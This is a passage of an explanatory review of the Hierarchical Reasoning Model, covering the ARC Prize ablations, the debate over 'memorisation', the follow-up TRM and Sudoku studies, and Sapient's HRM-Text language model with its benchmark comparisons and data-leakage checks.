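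The guess could also overestimate HRM. When Liao and Gu trained a U-Net, a standard image-processing network, on one puzzle at a time, it solved 0.75% of the tasks. CompressARC's 20% depends heavily on its specialised design, which HRM does not share, although augmentation might partly compensate. *How to Train Your HRM* (2026) later studied HRMs specialised for single tasks, but that specialisation was the last of three training stages and followed pretraining on other data, so this is not quite the missing experiment.

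### Fewer augmented copies

HRM normally trains on up to 1,000 variants of each task. In the fourth ablation, training on 300 variants worked nearly as well, and training on 30 came within 4% of the best performance. ARC Prize found that this augmentation helps mainly during training. A model trained on many variants lost little performance when fewer of them were used in the vote at test time. The team couldn't test larger votes because HRM can't process variants it hasn't trained on. They also didn't find out which kinds of augmentation help most.

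This result means that most of HRM's puzzle embeddings add very little to the score. Each variant needs its own embedding, so using 30 variants per task instead of 1,000 would shrink the embeddings for ARC-AGI-1 from about 490 million numbers to about 15 million, fewer than the network itself has.

### Did HRM memorise the answers?

In its summary, the team attributes most of HRM's score to "memorizing solutions" to the tasks in the test, and in the same post it says there was no data leakage. These claims can both be true because a "solution" can be a method as well as an answer. HRM trains on the evaluation tasks' demonstration pairs but not on the answers to the test inputs. For each task, it stores a way of turning inputs into outputs, which it then has to apply to a grid whose answer it has never seen.

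"Memorizing" is a poor word for this. A network that had only memorised the demonstration pairs of the falling-squares puzzle could reproduce their outputs, but it could not work out where to put the squares in a new grid. Further down, ARC Prize describes the process better, as using the demonstration pairs to encode "a program that performs the task" in the network's parameters. Its review of 2025, published that December, describes such methods in similar terms and does not mention memorising. Training at test time was also not unusual by then. According to Chollet and colleagues, all the top teams in the 2024 contest adapted their systems to each task during the test, by further training or by search.

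The wording misled people. Kellogg (2025) summed up the finding as "it mostly just memorized answers" in a Bluesky thread, *HRM confirmed by ARC-AGI team, but also dismissed as non-generalizable*. In the same thread, Kellogg called HRM's score "a legit result" with "no cheating", which is right but hard to reconcile with memorised answers. The verified run is the best evidence against memorisation, because Sapient did not have the hidden tasks and so could not have trained on their answers.

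HRM recognises a task only by its puzzle embedding, so a trained HRM cannot attempt a new ARC puzzle, however simple the rule. It would first have to train on the new puzzle's examples, whereas a person or a language model can try the puzzle as soon as they see the examples. Much of HRM's ability to work out new rules therefore lies in the training procedure, and the finished network cannot use that ability on its own.

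According to ARC Prize, Sapient's researchers told the team that replacing the embeddings with worked examples, which the network would read alongside the test input, is a complex engineering challenge. The team did not repeat Sapient's earlier comparison, in which embeddings had done better on ARC. Sapient's researchers also said they were working on separating training from testing so that they could enter HRM in the 2025 ARC Prize contest.

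### Sapient's response and the untested claims

Sapient does not appear to have published a direct reply to the analysis. Three months later, Chen still credited the design, telling Roytburg, "Just with a change in the architecture, it gave the model a lot of ..." Roytburg's article does not mention the ablations. Chen's remark is defensible if "architecture" includes the outer loop, which Sapient did build into HRM, but much less so if it means only the slow and fast modules that gave the model its name.

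HRM produces an answer grid directly, without writing out the rule it is using. The ARC Prize team's most pessimistic claim was that this approach "will not generalize", a hypothesis it did not test. Ndea's own research is on systems that do write explicit programs, so its researchers have reasons to favour that approach. Kellogg took the team to mean that HRM won't work beyond ARC-style problems, but the team's experiments covered no other kind. The post lists as open questions whether HRM can generalise beyond its training data and whether the learned stopping signal could improve accuracy at test time.

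The largest gap in the ARC Prize team's analysis is Sudoku and mazes, because the team ran its ablations only on ARC. Sapient's case for depth is strongest on Sudoku, where extra segments at test time did help and HRM beat a recurrent transformer of equal depth. A Sudoku solver may have to follow a guess through many steps before reaching a contradiction, so the hierarchy could matter more on Sudoku than on ARC, and the team's results can't rule that out.

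## Has later work shown that the hierarchy matters?

Since the ARC Prize analysis, other researchers have run similar ablations on Sudoku, and Sapient has applied the design to language. In this work, "hierarchy" can mean that a model has two internal states, that it has two separate networks, or that it updates one part more often than the other. An experiment can remove one of these features and keep the others, so some results that seem to conflict are compatible.

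### TRM: one network instead of two

In October 2025 Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung's AI lab in Montreal, introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). It replaces HRM's two four-layer networks with a single two-layer network $f$. It keeps two states but gives them plainer roles: $y$ is the current answer and $z$ is working memory. With $x$ as the encoded puzzle, each round consists of six updates of $z$ and one of $y$:

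$$z \leftarrow f(x + y + z) \quad \text{(six times)}, \qquad y \leftarrow f(y + z)$$

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) can use one network to update both $z$ and the answer because the network receives the puzzle as input only when updating $z$. Each segment consists of three rounds. TRM keeps HRM's outer refinement loop, augmentation and puzzle embeddings.

TRM also replaces the one-step gradient with backpropagation through all seven updates of the last round, so it does not need HRM's assumption that the states have reached a fixed point. Its simpler stopping signal removes the second run of the network that ACT needed in training.

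The scores below are percentages of puzzles solved. For ARC, they cover the public tasks. The second version of TRM replaces attention, which transformers use to combine information from different cells, with a simpler layer.

| Benchmark | HRM (27M parameters) | TRM with attention (7M) | TRM without attention (5M on Sudoku, 19M elsewhere) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 40.3 | 44.6 | 29.6 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 5.0 | 7.8 | 2.4 |
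| Sudoku-Extreme | 55.0 | 74.7 | 87.4 |
| Maze-Hard | 74.5 | 85.3 | 0.0 |

TRM's best scores come from two versions, but the version with attention beat HRM on all four benchmarks with about a quarter of the parameters. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that TRM won the $50,000 first prize for papers in the 2025 contest.

Jolicoeur-Martineau's ablations on Sudoku test the parts of the hierarchy separately. Giving TRM separate networks for the two updates doubled its parameters and lowered its score from 87.4% to 82.4%. Merging the two states into one lowered the score much more, to 71.9%, and splitting the working memory into several states gave 77.6%. These results are evidence against separate H and L networks but for having two states. TRM also keeps two speeds, updating $z$ six times as often as $y$.

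Restoring HRM's one-step gradient caused the biggest drop, cutting TRM's score to 56.5%, barely above HRM's 55.0%. HRM's lower Sudoku score may therefore be due mainly to this training shortcut. All these ablations used only 1,000 training puzzles, and Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that small networks did better because they overfit less. With plenty of data, a second network might reduce the score less.

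On ARC, TRM has much the same dependencies as HRM. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) examined the trained model that ARC Prize had used to verify TRM. With one attempt per task, the model solved 40% of the public tasks when its answer was chosen by a vote over 1,000 variants of each puzzle, and 29.25% when it ran once on the original puzzle. With a wrong or blank puzzle identifier, and so the wrong puzzle embedding, it solved none, as one would expect.

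Roye-Azar and colleagues also read out an answer after each recursion step. The first step's answers scored 38.25%, about 94% of the final score, and steps beyond the four used in training added nothing. The recursion could still matter in training by helping the network learn a good first step. That would fit ARC Prize's finding that HRM gains more from the loop in training than at test time.

### Sudoku without the H-module

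The most direct test of HRM's own hierarchy on Sudoku is *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2025), by Ge, Liao and Poggio at MIT. They removed the H-module and expanded the L-module from four layers to eight, leaving a plain transformer with a single state inside the outer refinement loop. This model performed as well as HRM or slightly better, and it trained in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes on the same type of chip.

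Ge and colleagues also argue that HRM's training method is less novel than it seems. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps, learn to turn a noisy image into a clean one without backpropagating through the whole sequence. HRM similarly learns to turn a half-finished state into the answer. When they let the stopping signal end the loop at test time, accuracy did not improve, and running the maximum number of segments worked best. Still, some hard puzzles needed only two to four segments.

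A year later, *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* compared Sapient's released Sudoku model with four other networks. The networks that refined their answers repeatedly did far better than those that did not, and an eight-layer recurrent transformer with a single state solved slightly more puzzles than HRM. This conflicts with the original HRM paper, in which HRM beat a recurrent transformer of equal depth. The new comparison used only 500 test puzzles and did not repeat Sapient's experiment exactly, but together with the MIT result, it leaves little support for the idea that Sudoku needs HRM's hierarchy.

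### What the two states do

The same study also tested what each state contributes by interfering with it while HRM was running. On Sudoku, the H-state holds the developing solution. Freezing it early reduced cell accuracy by 9.1 points, while freezing the L-state made almost no difference. When the researchers inserted the H-state from another puzzle, HRM's answer shifted towards that puzzle and overwrote some of the given digits.

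The division of labour was different in mazes. Inserting another maze's L-state from the fourth step onwards destroyed about half of the valid paths, while inserting another maze's H-state had little effect until the final step. The L-state therefore holds the route while HRM works on it, and the H-state matters most when HRM produces its answer. Some of this follows from the design, because the output network reads only the H-state.

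These results don't fit a fixed arrangement in which H plans and L fills in the details. The states also hold overlapping information, since simple classifiers could detect broken Sudoku rules from either one with about 88% accuracy. However, erasing the directions those classifiers relied on did no more damage than erasing random ones, so HRM doesn't necessarily use the information that researchers can read from its states.

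### Reasoning or guessing?

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, conclude nearly the opposite of Chen, who has described HRM as thinking rather than guessing. They first tested the fixed-point assumption, which is that HRM will keep a correct answer once it has found one. This held on hard Sudokus like those in the training set. On very easy ones, HRM's answer stayed stable only about 75% of the time, and HRM sometimes failed a puzzle with a single empty cell.

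Ren and Liu attribute the failures on easy puzzles to the training data, which contained only very hard puzzles. When they added an easier copy of each puzzle, with some of the blanks filled in, the failures disappeared. Accuracy on hard puzzles rose from 55.0% to 59.9%.

On individual hard puzzles, HRM's error usually stays flat for many segments and then drops suddenly to zero. The average error across these puzzles falls smoothly from segment to segment, which looks like steady refinement. In some failures, the state settles at a false fixed point, where the grid has few rule violations but is wrong. HRM tends to stay at the first fixed point it reaches, whether or not it is correct.

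If HRM gets stuck because of where it starts, trying more starting points should help. Ren and Liu swapped the digits in each puzzle to make nine equivalent versions and took a vote over the answers, which raised accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%. Voting over ten snapshots of the network from the same training run gave 64.2%. Combining both methods with the easier training puzzles gave 96.9%, but required many runs per puzzle.

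The word "guessing" slightly understates what HRM does, since the network gets 81 cells right at once. Ren and Liu suggest that HRM may be searching for a solution by reducing the number of rule violations, and getting trapped where every small change makes things worse, a familiar weakness of search methods. Their study does not test the hierarchy, because it treats each segment as a single unit, but it does undermine the mathematical argument for HRM's one-step gradient.

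### HRM-Text

In May 2026 Sapient released HRM-Text, a one-billion-parameter language model. In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept HRM's two modules but changed most of the design around them. Each module has 16 layers. To predict a token, the model runs the L-module three times and the H-module once, then repeats the cycle once, for a total of 128 layers in sequence. It has no puzzle embedding, no ACT and no outer refinement loop, although that loop had contributed most to HRM's performance on ARC.

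Two of the changes keep training stable. "MagicNorm" rescales a module's output after every run so that the numbers do not grow as the runs accumulate. Backpropagation covers only the last two module runs at first, then gradually extends to the last five as training proceeds. HRM used a one-step gradient, and backpropagating through more steps had helped TRM.

HRM-Text skipped the usual training on raw text. It learned only from pairs of an instruction $x_q$ and a response $x_a$, and the training minimised

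$$-\log P(x_a \mid x_q)$$

so only errors in the response counted. Sapient combined this with an attention mask called PrefixLM, which lets each token of the instruction draw on later tokens of the instruction as well as earlier ones.

Training used 40 billion unique tokens, some of them more than once. It took 46 hours on 16 H100 chips, which comes to $1,472 at $2 per chip-hour. This very low figure covers only the final training run. It also excludes the cost of the AI models that wrote some of the training data, including worked solutions that Sapient used after removing their long reasoning passages.

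HRM-Text scored 60.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and 56.2% on MATH, a set of competition math problems. It also scored 82.2% on DROP, which tests understanding of a passage, and 81.9% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI. Sapient Intelligence warns on the model's information page, *HRM-Text-1B*, that the model is a starting point for further training, not a finished assistant.

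### How much comes from the architecture?

Wang and colleagues trained several models with roughly equal computing power. Each row below adds one change to the model in the row above.

| Model | MMLU | MATH | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, predicting all tokens | 40.55 | 35.44 | 38.24 |
| Predicting responses only | 47.72 | 47.04 | 54.24 |
| Adding the PrefixLM mask | 53.15 | 48.36 | 75.30 |
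| HRM instead of the transformer | 60.73 | 56.16 | 82.21 |

On MMLU, the training objective and the mask account for 12.6 of the 20.2 points gained, and the architecture accounts for the other 7.6. The proportions are almost the same on MATH. The split depends partly on the order in which the changes are made. With the ordinary objective and mask, switching from the transformer to HRM adds only 3.1 points on MMLU but 8.9 on MATH. This fits Sapient's view that recurrence helps more with reasoning than with knowledge.

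But this 7.6-point difference reflects the combined effect of recurrence and hierarchy. To separate them, Sapient compared HRM with a looped transformer, which repeats one stack of layers, and with RINS, another recurrent design. Sapient trained all three on the same number of tokens with about the same compute. On DROP, the looped transformer scored 76.2%, RINS 79.9% and HRM 82.2%. On MMLU, HRM beat both by at least four points. This is Sapient's best evidence for the hierarchy, because differences in data and compute cannot explain the result.

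The hierarchy may not explain all of HRM-Text's advantage over the looped baselines if those baselines lacked MagicNorm and the gradual extension of backpropagation. Wang and colleagues call both crucial to stable training and list them among the features that distinguish HRM-Text from generic looped transformers. HRM's scores also come from a single trained model, so there is no measure of how much they would vary between training runs.

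The comparison with TRM is harder to interpret. A one-billion-parameter TRM with fewer recursions was unstable in training and scored 44.1% on MATH. At 0.6 billion parameters, with the full number of recursions, TRM slightly outscored an HRM of the same size on most tests, including MATH (50.8% to 50.3%), but used twice the compute. With that much compute, Sapient could train the larger HRM that scored 56.2%. Separate networks therefore seem to be a good use of compute when a larger parameter count is acceptable. Both models have two states and two speeds, so comparing them cannot show whether those features help.

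Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, tested the states more directly. They trained looped language models with 730 million parameters, matched for depth and data, and found that separate H and L states brought no reliable gain. Placing the loop between ordinary layers at the start and end of the network helped more, raising the MATH500 score from 20.8% to 32.8%. These results do not refute Sapient's, because Huang and colleagues had not yet tested separate H and L modules and trained on general text rather than instruction pairs. Still, theirs is the closest independent test, and its results are evidence against the hierarchy.

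### Is the comparison with larger models fair?

Sapient's publicity focuses on comparisons with models such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma, which Sapient estimates used up to 432 times as much training compute as HRM-Text. The comparison is arguably unfair because those models learned mostly from raw text, while HRM-Text practised answering questions from the start. Before Sapient limited the share of each source, nearly four fifths of its available tokens came from instruction collections such as FLAN and Tasksource, which adapt existing academic datasets. *Mimir* (Schneider-Kamp, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) describes HRM-Text's data as dominated by multiple-choice tasks, the format used in the MMLU benchmark.

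Sapient argues that people use language models to respond to instructions, so spending most of the training on predicting raw text is wasteful. That is a reasonable defence of the training method, and the matched comparisons suggest that the architecture also helps somewhat. But they also show that a model trained this way can beat much larger ones without HRM. Sapient's ordinary one-billion-parameter transformer scored 75.3% on DROP, above every outside model in Sapient's comparison, including the seven-billion-parameter Olmo3, which scored 71.5%.

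Wang and colleagues checked whether benchmark questions had leaked into the training data by searching for matching runs of 13 or 20 tokens. Only DROP showed a significant effect, and only with the shorter runs. About 31% of its questions overlapped almost entirely with the training data, but HRM-Text still scored 81.1% on the questions with no overlap, so copied answers probably don't explain the scores. But the test would miss reworded questions, and it cannot measure how much practice on similar tasks helped.

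Sapient Intelligence's press release credits the scores to "an independent April 2026 verification" but does not name the verifier. The paper and the model's information page do not either.

Better outside evidence came in August from the Danish team behind Mimir, which tested the released HRM-Text model itself. The team measured 58.7% on MMLU, 56.0% on MATH and 78.1% on DROP, so Sapient's scores largely hold up. But the rival models scored higher than Sapient had reported. Qwen 3.5 2B scored 34.2% on MATH in Sapient's table and 55.7% in the Danish tests, almost level with HRM-Text. Differences in prompts or model versions might explain why the two Qwen scores differ, but Sapient's large lead on MATH clearly depends on the test conditions. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, HRM-Text still led by 11 points.

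Researchers outside Sapient have also trained new models with its design. *LoopVL* (2026), a paper on a model for images and text, used HRM-Text's open code and data to train its own language model. Mimir is a 1.78-billion-parameter model with HRM-Text's architecture and mostly different data. Its improved version had the highest average scores among the models under two billion parameters that the team tested. Schneider-Kamp and colleagues compared Mimir with existing models, but not with a transformer trained on the same data, so its success could be due to the data.

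Mimir's two modules are not interchangeable. Changing the number of updates to the fast module (L) after training lowered Mimir's scores gradually, while changing the number of updates to the slow module (H) made the model fail. However, a model with only one module might have learned to do just as well.
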